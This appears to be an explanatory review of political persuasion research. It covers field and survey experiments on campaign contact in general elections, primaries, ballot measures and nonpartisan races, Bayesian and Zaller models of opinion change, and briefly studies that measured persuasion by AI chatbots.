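# Persuasion on unfamiliar, low-salience and low-information political questions, and what it implies for AI persuaders

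## Kinds of political question and how persuasion is measured

Political persuasion is the attempt to change people's opinions or votes with messages such as television advertisements, leaflets, phone calls, doorstep conversations and, more recently, conversations with AI chatbots. Political scientists in the United States have measured its effects in real campaigns for more than two decades, and their results depend heavily on what voters are deciding. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) drew on 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of essentially zero in the last two months of a general election between a Republican and a Democrat. In votes on policy proposals, the same methods moved opinion by about three percentage points on average, and several experiments also found effects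 in contests within a party.

Policy proposals appear on the ballot without a party label, and they tend to concern issues that voters know little about, have heard little about and hold no firm view on. Any of these could make voters easier to persuade, but they lead to different predictions for a new question on which the parties have already taken sides. Voters should be hard to persuade on such a question if the missing label explains the effect, and easy to persuade if missing knowledge does.

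The near-zero result for general elections revived the minimal-effects thesis. In the 1940s and 1950s, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their collaborators studied presidential campaigns and concluded that they mostly reinforced what voters already thought. Later reviewers largely rejected the thesis, and a common objection was that campaigns do persuade people but rival advertising cancels the effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that this cannot explain a zero effect in a randomised experiment, because the rival campaign does not know which voters received the message and so cannot aim its response at them alone. Their version of the thesis covers only direct persuasion through contact and advertising in general elections, so campaigns could still raise turnout or gain votes by changing a candidate's positions.

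### The contests

American voters often face several kinds of choice on one ballot. A general election decides who will hold an office, and the ballot usually shows each candidate's party. An earlier primary decides which candidate will represent a party in the general election. Everyone running in a Democratic primary is a Democrat, so the party label doesn't help voters choose. A down-ballot race is for an office below the top one on the ballot, such as state legislator, state attorney general or judge. Some of these races are partisan, while in nonpartisan races the ballot shows only the candidates' names. Research on down-ballot races came late. Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw knew of no published work on advertising in state-level races such as those for attorney general. A ballot measure is a policy proposal that voters accept or reject directly, much like a referendum elsewhere.

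A party cue is information about which side a voter's party is on, such as a party label on the ballot or a leader's public statement. Ballot measures never have a party label, but a governor can give voters a cue by campaigning for one. Kalla and Broockman classify contests by type, and count party cues as absent from every primary and every ballot measure. This is accurate for what is printed on the ballot, but less accurate for measures the parties have fought over in public.

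### Experiments, control groups and contact

A persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion or vote choice between people given a message and a comparable group not given it. Making the groups comparable is hard because people who open the door to a canvasser differ from people who do not, so researchers assign the message at random and use the remaining people as a control group. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, compare this to a trial in which some patients receive a drug and others a sugar pill.

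In a field experiment, people receive the message in ordinary life, by post, phone or at the door, and researchers measure their opinions later in a separate survey. Some field experiments measure real votes instead. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared the Democratic vote share across precincts, the small districts in which officials count votes, and found that social media advertisements had only a small effect. In a survey experiment, the questionnaire includes the message, and people answer minutes after seeing it. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments on real campaign advertisements. Their control groups watched a public service video on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving.

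Survey experiments are popular partly because they are cheap. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, estimated that a study able to detect a small effect might cost under $500 as a survey experiment and over $1,000,000 as a field experiment of the usual design. But a survey experiment guarantees attention and measures opinion before participants have had time to forget the message or hear the other side. For down-ballot advertisements in 2020, the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* give an average effect of 1.51 points in surveys and 0.015 in the field, a rough conversion factor of 100.

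In field experiments, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message, but many of those people never receive it. Broockman and colleagues give the example of a canvass that shifts opinion by 5 points among the people it reaches but reaches only 20% of its list. The difference between the whole assigned group and the control group is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 point. That 1 point is called the intent-to-treat effect, and the 5 points are the complier average causal effect, where "compliers" are people who receive the message if and only if the researchers assign it to them. Low contact also means that researchers need a larger sample. An effect one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as many people to detect, which in this example means 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. One remedy is for canvassers to visit the control group too, with an unrelated placebo message, so that researchers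 can compare only the people who came to the door. Kalla and Broockman used effects among people actually reached wherever they could, so low contact does not explain their estimate of zero effect.

Chance alone makes two random groups differ a little, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. If they repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, researchers cannot rule out that the message had no effect. The width matters as much, because a wider interval means a less certain estimate. For late contact in general elections, the average across the earlier studies in Kalla and Broockman's review was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55, which rules out a large average effect. Their average for primaries was much larger, at 4.5 points, but much less certain, with an interval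 from −1.4 to 10.4.

### Points on a scale and points of vote share

Many survey experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in "percentage points". Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested AI persuaders on British political questions. A 10-point shift on this scale is different from a 10-point shift in vote share, because the effect on votes depends on how many people are near the middle. If 100 people are all at 70 and a message moves them all to 80, the average rises by 10 points but no votes change, because everyone was already in favour. If instead ten of the 100 move from 45 to 55 and the other ninety don't move, the average rises by only 1 point, but the vote in favour rises by 10 points.

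Hewitt and colleagues calculated the effects of political advertisements in two ways. They asked people how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a 0–10 scale and rescaled the answers to 0–100. As a check, they also converted the answers into votes, counting 0 to 4 as no vote, 5 as half a vote and 6 to 10 as a vote. The average down-ballot advertisement of 2020 had an effect of 1.2 points by the first method and 1.5 by the second. These figures are close, but they may not be in other studies, and agreement with a policy can't be converted into vote share when nobody is about to vote on it.

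The choice of comparison can also increase the measured effect. If a message for a candidate raises support by 2 points relative to no message, and a message for the opponent lowers it by 2, the effect is 2 points when the first message is compared with no message and 4 when the two messages are compared with each other. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) made the second kind of comparison for the 2024 US presidential election. Every participant talked with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The two groups finished 2.9 points apart on a 0–100 preference scale, and the gap in stated vote choice was 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. Within the group that heard the case for each candidate, the change from before to after the conversation was smaller, at 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.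 These before-and-after figures lack a control group, but they are closer to what people ordinarily mean by a persuasion effect.

Comparisons between AI and older forms of campaigning often overlook these differences. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compared the 2 to 3 points from the presidential experiment with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one point, and inferred that AI persuasion is of a different magnitude. Some of that gap may be real, but the advertising estimate rests on field experiments about votes, while the AI figure comes from a for-versus-against comparison on a preference scale straight after the conversation.

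Unfamiliar candidates create a measurement problem. In part of the 2018 data that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, respondents could answer "no opinion". People who had not seen the advertisement chose this answer more often than people who had, probably because they did not know who the candidate was. Excluding the people who chose it leaves two groups that no longer match, which may bias the estimated effect.

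### Five conditions

The absence of a party cue concerns the information that accompanies a choice, while the other four conditions concern what people know, notice, have heard and feel about that choice.

On a low-information question, most people asked know few relevant facts. Researchers can check this with a short quiz. Voters can also lack relevant facts in prominent partisan races. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, many voters who supported abortion rights did not realise that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share their position. Rogers and Nickerson found that a mailer correcting this mistake changed votes, in an experiment that Kalla and Broockman review.

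Salience is the amount of public and personal attention a question receives. A novel issue is one that has only recently entered public debate, so most people have heard few arguments about it. Novelty is distinct from low salience. The outbreak of a war is new and fills the news, while the rules for electing a county surveyor are old and almost nobody thinks about them. Attention also doesn't guarantee knowledge, since people can follow a question closely and have the facts wrong.

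Attitude strength is how firmly someone holds an opinion, and its signs are stability over time and resistance to argument. If resistance to argument defines strength, then the claim that weak attitudes are easier to change is true by definition and explains nothing. To use strength as an explanation, researchers have to measure it before people receive the message, for example by asking the same question twice some months apart. An extreme answer is a poor measure of strength. In a ballot-measure experiment by Lin and colleagues, people who began as strong opponents of legalising psychedelic drugs still ended about 15 points more favourable than a control group.

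The table sets four contests against the five conditions. Its entries are judgements about a typical voter.

| Contest | No party cue | Little knowledge | Low salience | Novelty | Weak attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential general election | No | No | No | No | No |
| Abortion ballot measure | No label, but the parties' views are well known | Not of the topic; often of the text | No | Only the proposal | No |
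| Nonpartisan judicial race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, for the names | Yes |
| State legislative race with party labels | No | Yes, about the candidates | Yes, until late | Often, for the candidates | About the candidates, not the parties |

If familiarity and strong feeling protected opinions, abortion measures should be among the hardest to influence, but the one test included in Kalla and Broockman shows no sign of this. Keane and Nickerson studied phone calls and canvassing on a "fetus personhood" measure and estimated an effect of 6.3 points. Four other measures in the same study, on subjects such as campaign donations and affirmative action, gave estimates between 3.0 and 4.2. The interval for the abortion measure runs from 0.4 to 12.2, too wide to conclude that it was easier to influence than the others. Broockman and colleagues found a precise null for a door-to-door canvass aimed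 at attitudes to abortion in general. One possible explanation for both results is that a campaign can change people's votes on a particular proposal by telling them what it would do, without changing what they think about abortion.

The judicial case comes from North Carolina in 2016. Canvassers from Working America, a group affiliated with the trade union federation AFL-CIO, talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races and left flyers about the governor's race, which had party labels, and a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The conversations had no detectable effect by election day. Soon after delivery, the flyers had an estimated effect of 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and 0.07 in the governor's race. These are roughly 9 and 3.5 points by Kalla and Broockman's rule of thumb that 0.02 standard deviations is about one point in an evenly split contest.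 They read the court result as support for their view that party cues block persuasion, but the support is weak. The standard errors, 0.08 and 0.05, are too large for a firm conclusion about the gap, and some people may have answered the survey with the flyer in front of them. A nonpartisan judicial race also meets all five conditions at once, so even a very precise estimate would not show which of them mattered.

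In state legislative races, voters see a party label but know little about the candidates, which helps separate the label's effect from that of other information. Doherty and Adler tested campaign mailers in such races, and Kalla and Broockman reanalysed their data. Mailers sent months before the election raised support by 3.0 points when researchers asked soon afterwards, but the effect had disappeared among the same people closer to election day. The same mailers sent late had an estimated effect of 1.6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero and not clearly different from 3.0 either. So a party label alone does not prevent persuasion, at least while the campaign is quiet. Kalla and Broockman think that news coverage and competing messages remove the opportunity for persuasion as the election approaches. But voters also pay more attention, learn more and settle their opinions over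 the same weeks. Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes one factor alone, such as showing half the respondents an unknown judge's name with a party label and the rest only the name.

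## Contests without a party label: primaries, ballot measures and nonpartisan races

Kalla and Broockman argue that a campaign message can change a vote by giving voters a fact or argument they did not have, or by making something they already knew matter more to their decision. They think neither is likely to work late in a general election.

Campaign information fails to persuade because voters have already heard most of it. By election day, they have had weeks of news coverage and have kept the facts and arguments they care about. They may still know little about the candidates, but a leaflet is unlikely to add much. What they do learn tends to push them towards the party they already prefer. Americans' policy views have come to line up closely with their party's, so few Democrats will learn anything about a Democratic candidate's positions that makes them vote Republican. The exceptions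 are "cross-pressured" voters, who prefer one party but agree with the other on an issue they care about, and there are fewer of them than there used to be.

Reminders fail for another reason. Experiments by the political scientist James Druckman and others found that emphasising one side of an issue changes opinions less when people also hear the other side or have a clear cue to go by. In a general election, the press and the rival campaigns bring up every consideration, and the party label is a cue that makes most of them irrelevant to many voters.

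Primaries and ballot measures have no party label, so Kalla and Broockman expect messages to work there even shortly before the vote. Their predictions depend on the label and on timing:

| Contest | Party cue | Close to the election | Will contact persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Yes | Yes | No |
| General election | Yes | No | Yes, but the effect will fade before the election |
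| Primary or ballot measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Primary or ballot measure | No | No | Yes, but the effect may fade before the election |

These predictions depend more on the party label than the argument behind them does. If voters stop learning because they have already heard everything, they should also stop learning during a primary that fills the news for weeks. Many ballot measures get so little coverage that voters could learn something new from a leaflet, with or without party labels on the ballot. Evidence that voters are easier to influence on ballot measures is therefore equally consistent with the party-label explanation and with a lack of knowledge.

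### The pooled results

Kalla and Broockman tested the predictions with a meta-analysis, which averages the estimates of many studies. They looked for every public study that could credibly isolate the effect of campaign contact or advertising. Most were randomised experiments. They also asked other researchers for unpublished work.

| Contest and type of contact | Estimates | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
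|---|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months, earlier studies | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, last two months, personal contact, with their own studies added | 25 | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, last two months, mail, advertising and other impersonal contact | 16 | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Primaries | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

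An average effect of 0.13 points means contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the top of the interval corresponds to about one in 175. The earlier evidence was weakest for personal contact, where eight studies had an average effect of −2 points and a standard error of 1.7. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Kalla and Broockman's own canvassing studies with Working America increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average stayed close to zero.

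The gap between general elections and ballot measures looks real, and it is clearest for mail. Most estimates for mail about ballot measures are between 1.6 and 2.8 points, while the upper end of the interval for impersonal contact in general elections is 0.83 points.

The evidence that persuasion works in primaries is weaker. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant, but the interval for their average includes zero. That average combines seven estimates from five studies, and three of the estimates come from a single race for county commissioner. In that race, the estimated effect was 18.3 points for visits by volunteers, 18.6 for phone calls and 42.3 for visits by the candidate, all with very wide intervals. The two precise estimates are far smaller, at 1.4 points for mail in a primary for the US House and 0.4 for recorded phone calls in a primary for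 a state supreme court.

The average is as high as 4.5 points because the meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from contest to contest, which gives small, imprecise studies more weight than their precision alone would. Weighting the seven estimates only by precision gives an average of about 1.2 points. This is still higher than in general elections, but by closer to one point than four. Kalla and Broockman also list two experiments with lawn signs in primaries, which they left out of the average, as they did with lawn signs in general elections. Both gave estimates of −1.4 points, but with standard errors of 3.1 and 5.7, they are too imprecise to be very informative.

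For ballot measures, the 23 estimates also come from only five studies. Twelve are from one mail programme in Oregon, and five are from Keane and Nickerson's study of phone calls and canvassing. Those five may be too high. To convert the original results into percentage points, Kalla and Broockman treated them as counts of "no" votes in an average precinct and divided them by the number of ballots. For the measure on affirmative action, this gives a "no" share of 9.4% in the control precincts, although the statewide vote was within two points of a tie. The original figures were probably the lead of "no" over "yes". If so, the effects on vote share would be half as large, between about 1.5 and 3.2 points instead of 3.0 and 6.3, which is still positive and closer to the results from Oregon.

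### Canvassing and flyers in Philadelphia, Washington and North Carolina

The largest effect in Kalla and Broockman's own studies came from a primary. In April 2015, six weeks before Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor, Working America's canvassers talked with voters about Jim Kenney, one of several candidates for an open seat. They asked people to name the city's most urgent priority, then made the case for Kenney on that issue. The control group had a doorstep conversation about Social Security. In a survey about a week later, support for Kenney was 0.23 standard deviations, or about 11 points, higher among people who had heard the case for him. Kalla and Broockman call this nearly three times their average for other primaries, but that average was 4.5 points, so the effect was closer to two and a half times as large.

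The study was small. Canvassers reached 419 people, of whom 194 answered the survey, according to the Kalla and Broockman appendix, and the interval around the estimated effect runs from about 2 to 20 points. People who had heard about Kenney were also more likely to respond, with 110 of 211 answering compared with 84 of 208 in the control group. If the conversation made Kenney's supporters keener to answer, the two sets of respondents were no longer comparable. The researchers found no imbalance in the characteristics they had measured beforehand, including opinions of Kenney, but this doesn't rule the problem out. In the last week of the campaign, they estimated an effect of 9 points after adjusting for people's earlier answers and 1.4 points without the adjustment, neither of which is clearly different from zero.

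Five months after the Philadelphia canvass, Working America canvassed in a contest with party labels, a special election for a seat in Washington's state legislature. Kalla and Broockman measured the effect soon afterwards and found that the canvass had raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, or 0.12 standard deviations. The Philadelphia effect was twice as large, but the standard errors, 0.09 and 0.05, are too big to show that the two effects differ. Kalla and Broockman treat the Washington canvass as early contact, and its effect had faded by the time of a survey after the election. But it took place six to seven weeks before the vote, about as far ahead as the Philadelphia canvass and within the two months that they count as late elsewhere. By that cut-off, their theory predicts no effect. Perhaps a party label blocks persuasion less when voters have hardly heard of the candidates,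 as is common in a special election for a state legislature.

In North Carolina, canvassers left the flyers about the nonpartisan Supreme Court race and the partisan race for governor on the same visit, so neither the timing nor the choice of voters can explain a difference between the two results. The estimates were 0.18 standard deviations for the court and 0.07 for governor, a gap of 0.11. If their errors are independent, the interval for this gap runs from about −0.07 to 0.29. The same people answered about both races, so the errors are probably correlated, which would narrow the interval, but only a strong correlation would make it exclude zero. A later phase of the same programme, without random assignment, produced estimates of 0.14 for the court and 0.07 for governor. Kalla and Broockman tested all four estimates together and found no more variation than chance would produce.

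The flyers also differed in content. The one about the governor's race attacked the Republican incumbent for supporting a law that banned transgender people from using bathrooms matching their gender identity, and said the law had cost the state billions of dollars. The flyer seemed to move Black voters towards the Democrat and white voters away. The average effect may therefore be small because two larger reactions partly cancelled out, not because the party label prevented any reaction. Because of this result, Working America removed many white voters from its lists for the rest of the campaign.

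### Oregon's ballot guides

The best evidence on ballot measures comes from *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2012). The researchers worked with Defend Oregon, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money to influence elections). In 2008 it planned to mail most households in the state a guide that supported four of the twelve measures on the ballot and opposed the other eight. Rogers and Middleton randomly selected 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive none. Together these precincts had 320,921 registered voters, about 18% of the state's electorate. The outcome was the official vote count, so the results do not depend on who answers a survey or whether people report their votes honestly.

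They measured the effect on the vote margin, the percentage voting "yes" minus the percentage voting "no". If one voter in 100 switches sides, the margin changes by two points, so effects on the margin are twice as large as effects on vote share. The guides moved the margin in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures, by between 2.5 and 6 points. The average across all twelve was 3.5 points of margin, or about 1.75 points of vote share.

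The guides had no detectable effect on the other two measures, on voting rules for school boards and the start date of new electoral districts. Only one of the five versions of the guide mentioned them, and it reached about a fifth of the targeted households. Both measures also faced almost no opposition and passed by more than 40 points. The guides probably had no detectable effect because few people read about these measures and few opponents were left to convert.

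Earlier studies disagreed about whether campaigns can influence ballot measures, and some suggested that campaigns can help defeat a measure but not pass one. Those studies compared spending with results, which is unreliable because groups may spend more when they expect a close vote. Rogers and Middleton found effects in both directions. The guides increased support for two of the measures that Defend Oregon favoured and reduced support for all eight that it opposed. Turnout hardly changed, and the number of voters who left the question blank hardly changed on eleven of the twelve measures, so the guides must have worked mainly by changing how people voted.

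The guides may have changed the outcome of two measures. Voters rejected one on mandatory minimum sentences by about 2 points and one on the political use of public resources by 1 point, and the guides had moved the margin on each 5 or 6 points toward rejection. Rogers and Middleton conclude that both would otherwise have passed. That conclusion assumes the guides also worked in larger precincts, which were not part of the experiment. Among the precincts in the experiment, the effect did not vary with size.

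The guides were also cheap. Rogers and Middleton calculate a cost of $1.84 per vote added to the margin on each measure, compared with $40 in the campaign that same year that corrected voters' mistakes about an Oregon senator's position on abortion. Most of this difference arises because twelve measures shared the cost of one mailing. If the whole cost had gone towards a single measure with the average effect, each vote would have cost about $22, a little over half the figure for the Senate campaign.

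The guides' effect on voters' opinions is less clear. They were short, looked factual and recommended a vote on each measure. Moderate households received a version that seemed even-handed, while the version for conservative households emphasised government waste and taxes. Oregon votes entirely by mail, and Rogers and Middleton suggest that people may have filled in their ballots with the guide beside them. Some may have accepted its arguments, while others may have copied its recommendations, much as voters in a general election follow the party label. Copying would support Kalla and Broockman's view that the lack of a label leaves people open to influence. But it would be little evidence that an argument can change what people think of a policy, or that the guides would still have an effect if people voted at a polling station.

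### Rival explanations

A randomised experiment shows that the Oregon guides changed votes on ballot measures, and others show that mail rarely changes votes in general elections. Attributing this difference to the missing party label is still an inference, because researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the type of contest. Ballot measures differ from general elections in other ways too, and the campaigns used different methods in different places and years.

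Selective publication could exaggerate the difference. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that found an effect, and Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up. More null results would barely change the average for general elections, which is already zero. But the averages for primaries and for ballot measures each depend on five studies, so a few missing null results could lower them noticeably. The Oregon results are less vulnerable, because Rogers and Middleton reported all twelve measures, including the two with no effect.

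One of the ballot measures in the meta-analysis came with obvious party cues. In 2011, Ohio held a referendum on a law that restricted collective bargaining by public employees. Republicans had passed the law, and Democrats and trade unions campaigned to repeal it. Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassing there had an effect of 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 10.6. This is the largest of the ballot-measure estimates that are clearly above zero, which suggests that knowing where the parties stand is not enough to block persuasion.

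Another possibility is saturation. Voters in a close general election may have seen so many leaflets and advertisements that one more makes no difference, even if all of them together changed many votes. A field experiment would then find no effect, because it measures only what the extra message adds. Kalla and Broockman reply that messages do persuade in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, nearly all of which were competitive. But they classify a contest as competitive if its result is uncertain, whether or not voters hear about it constantly. In 2008, Oregon had one of the country's most expensive Senate races, yet its voters could still be influenced on teachers' pay. This shows that heavy political messaging in general does not prevent persuasion, but not whether heavy messaging about the question itself would.

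They also point out that few voters receive other doorstep visits, so a canvasser's conversation should still be new. In their election-day survey, reported in the Kalla and Broockman appendix, 24% of people whom Working America had not canvassed remembered a campaign contacting them in person, while 92% remembered television advertisements and 55% remembered mail. Even a first conversation can easily repeat arguments that someone has already seen on television many times.

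Their most convincing reply, in an article for Good Authority, is that contact also failed to persuade in uncompetitive general elections, so saturation cannot be the whole reason. They accept that they don't know the combined effect of all a campaign's messages.

Two experiments published by the political scientist Alan Gerber in 2004 show this more clearly than the averages do. Both tested mail for a member of the US House, using official vote counts from wards. One took place in a primary that the incumbent expected to win easily, and the other in a general election against a very weak opponent who did not actively campaign, so voters in both races are unlikely to have been saturated with messages. According to the Kalla and Broockman appendix, the mail added 1.4 points in the primary (standard error 0.4) and 0.1 in the general election (0.25). This gap is too large to attribute to chance,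 and it is what the party-label explanation predicts. However, ward results cannot show whether the mail changed minds or brought more of the incumbent's supporters to the polls, and the turnout effect could matter more in a primary, where turnout is usually low.

Crowding probably plays some part. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analysed 240 field experiments on turnout and found smaller effects in midterm and presidential elections than in less prominent ones. The paper attributes this to greater attention and a crowded flow of messages. Party labels help people decide whom to vote for, not whether to vote, so they are unlikely to explain this pattern. But more people vote in prominent elections anyway, which leaves fewer for a campaign to mobilise. Turnout and persuasion may also respond differently to repeated contact.

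Studying contests that have no party labels but that voters hear a great deal about would be the clearest way to separate the effect of the label from the effects of knowledge and saturation. The best example in the meta-analysis is Pennsylvania's 2002 Democratic primary for governor, in which the two sides spent nearly $30 million, making it the most expensive primary in the state's history. Mail and phone calls should have worked there if the missing label is what matters, and failed if voters' knowledge or saturation matters more. The estimated effect was 2.3 points, with an interval from about −5 to 10, which is compatible with either outcome.

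## Why prior knowledge should limit what a message can do

A voter who has already heard the case for a candidate should learn little from one more leaflet. Kalla and Broockman use this idea to explain why late messages fail in general elections. It also implies that messages should have more effect on subjects people know little about. Political scientists have two formal accounts of why prior knowledge might limit persuasion. The Bayesian account treats opinion change as learning from evidence, and people resist because they are already certain. John Zaller's account separates hearing a message from agreeing with it, and people resist because they can tell that the message conflicts with their party or values.

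### Learning from evidence

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, describe a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, asked a dozen colleagues and concluded that the employee is doing badly. Another colleague then says the employee is very capable. The supervisor will probably treat this opinion as a mistake and hardly change their view, although it is as reliable as any of the others and would have counted for much more if it had come first.

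Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief after new evidence, makes this precise. A person's prior is what they believe before the message, together with how sure they are of it. In Gerber and Green's version, the prior is a bell curve. Its centre, μ, is the person's best guess, and its variance, σ₀², measures their uncertainty. A message points to some value x and has its own variance, σ₁², which is small for a thorough investigation and large for a rumour. After the message, the person's best guess is:

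μ + (x − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The fraction at the end is the weight on the message. It is close to 1 when the person is unsure and the source is reliable, and close to 0 when the person is sure and the source is unreliable. Each message also reduces the variance of the person's belief, to σ₀²σ₁² / (σ₀² + σ₁²), so the next message gets less weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people rate a proposal at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One is unsure, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20, and the other is sure, with a standard deviation of 5. Both hear a message that points to 80 and has a standard deviation of 20. The unsure person gives the message a weight of 400 / (400 + 400), or one half, so they move half of the 30 points. The sure person gives it a weight of 25 / (25 + 400), or about 6%. The table shows how each person responds to three such messages.

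| Messages heard | Unsure person | Sure person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One | 65 (+15) | 51.8 (+1.8) |
| Two | 70 (+5) | 53.3 (+1.6) |
| Three | 72.5 (+2.5) | 54.7 (+1.4) |

The unsure person's prior has the same weight as one message and the sure person's has the same weight as sixteen, so it would take sixteen messages to move the sure person 15 points. The difference in how far each message moves them shrinks from 13.2 points for the first message to 1.1 for the third, because the unsure person has less left to learn. The calculation assumes that each message is independent evidence, whereas someone who recognised a repeated leaflet would have no reason to move again.

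Now suppose the unsure person hears the message pointing to 80 and then an equally strong one pointing to 20. The first message moves them to 65. They give the second a weight of one third, so they move a third of the 45 points between 65 and 20, which brings them back to 50. If the order is reversed, they go down to 35 and then return to 50. In this model, whoever speaks first has an advantage only until the other side replies. Experiments that vary the order of arguments can test this.

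The exchange still makes the person more certain. The standard deviation of their belief has fallen from 20 to 11.5, so another message pointing to 80 would move them 7.5 points instead of 15. A balanced campaign can therefore leave average opinion unchanged but halve the effect of the next leaflet. This would help explain the weak effects in general elections, even if party labels played no role.

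People seem to learn more slowly than the formula implies. In experiments from the 1960s, participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns and estimated which urn it was. Coppock (2019) reports in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* that they consistently changed their estimates too little. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill found that people updated their beliefs about political facts at about 73% of the rate Bayes' rule implies, with a modest bias. At that rate, the unsure person above would move about 11 points instead of 15.

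Researchers can also mistake noise in survey answers for openness to persuasion. If people's answers vary at random, their opinions look less stable than they are. *Messages Received* (Bartels 1993) corrected for this in data from the 1980 US presidential campaign, and people's existing opinions then looked much more stable. In Bayesian terms, their priors were stronger, so the messages must have differed more from what people already believed to produce the changes that did occur. The new information had to be about three times as distinctive as researchers had supposed.

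The formula applies most clearly to beliefs about facts, such as whether a politician is honest. Opinions about policy also depend on what people value. Gerber and Green give the example of two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that courts sometimes execute innocent people. Two voters could believe both studies and still change their opinions in opposite directions, because one cares more about the murder rate and the other about wrongful executions. So someone who knows all the facts about a ballot measure may still be open to an argument about which matter most.

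### Hearing a message and accepting it

Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, set out what became known as the receive-accept-sample model. People receive some of the messages around them, accept some of those, and answer survey questions by sampling whatever considerations come to mind. For a single message, the chance that someone changes their opinion is:

chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

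People who pay attention to politics are more likely to come across a message and understand it. They are also more likely to reject it if it conflicts with their party or values, because they are better at noticing the conflict. The table illustrates this with invented percentages for a message that goes against people's predispositions.

| Attention to politics | Receive it from the news | Accept it if received | Change opinion after news coverage | Change opinion after a conversation |
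|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

When a message comes through the news, the least attentive people change least because most of them never hear it. They change most when a conversation guarantees that everyone receives the message, because then only acceptance matters. If the three groups are the same size, the average rises from 17% to 50%, and most of the increase comes from people who pay little attention to politics. A survey experiment also guarantees exposure, so it probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary campaigning, especially on inattentive people. A doorstep canvasser or a chatbot can provide that exposure in practice, but only to people who agree to talk.

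In Zaller's account, knowledge protects people from a message only if it connects the message to their values or party. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, quote Zaller's view that cueing messages carry this information, for instance by showing which politicians support an argument. A voter could know a lot about how a county assesses property tax and still have no cue about which side of a tax measure fits their politics. On a new issue where no such cues exist yet, attentive people lose their protection too. If everyone in the table accepted the message at the 80% rate, news coverage would change the minds of 8% of the least attentive and 72% of the most attentive.

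Political debates usually have two sides, and *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended the model to opposing messages. Attentive partisans receive both sides' messages but accept mainly their own side's, so a balanced debate should push the two sides' partisans further apart. The Bayesian model predicts no such split if both groups trust the sources equally.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested Zaller's predictions on Canada's 1988 election, when a proposed free trade agreement with the United States dominated the campaign. The subject was new and technical, but it got heavy coverage, and the parties took clear sides, with the governing Conservatives for the agreement and the Liberals and the New Democratic Party against it. The survey covered 3,609 voters, with about 80 interviews on each day of the campaign.

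As Zaller would expect, politically aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States; 65% of the most aware third knew, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But awareness did not affect acceptance as his model predicts. Among voters who knew the parties' positions and whose own party or views inclined them against closer ties, Dobrzynska and Blais estimated that the probability of supporting the agreement fell over the campaign by 66 points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware. The model predicts the larger change among the most aware.

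This is evidence against Zaller's model, but it is weaker than it seems. Everyone in the comparison already knew where the parties stood, so even the least aware voters had the cue that Zaller thinks people need to resist a message. Dobrzynska and Blais raise the more general problem that the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Neither intensity nor familiarity has an agreed definition, so researchers can usually interpret the campaign in a way that fits the result.

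Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the core of the model but thought the book had exaggerated how far political leaders shape opinion. One omission was the "issue public", a group of people with strong opinions on a single narrow issue. A proposal to restrict hunting, for example, might matter little to most voters but a great deal to hunters. So even when people know little about a question on average, a minority can be very hard to persuade.

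### When the message has already worked

Saturation in a close general election is an example of pretreatment, exposure to similar messages before an experiment begins. A message can have no effect in the experiment because earlier ones have already changed people's opinions. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper argued in a 2012 article that experimenters had paid too little attention to what people hear before a study starts.

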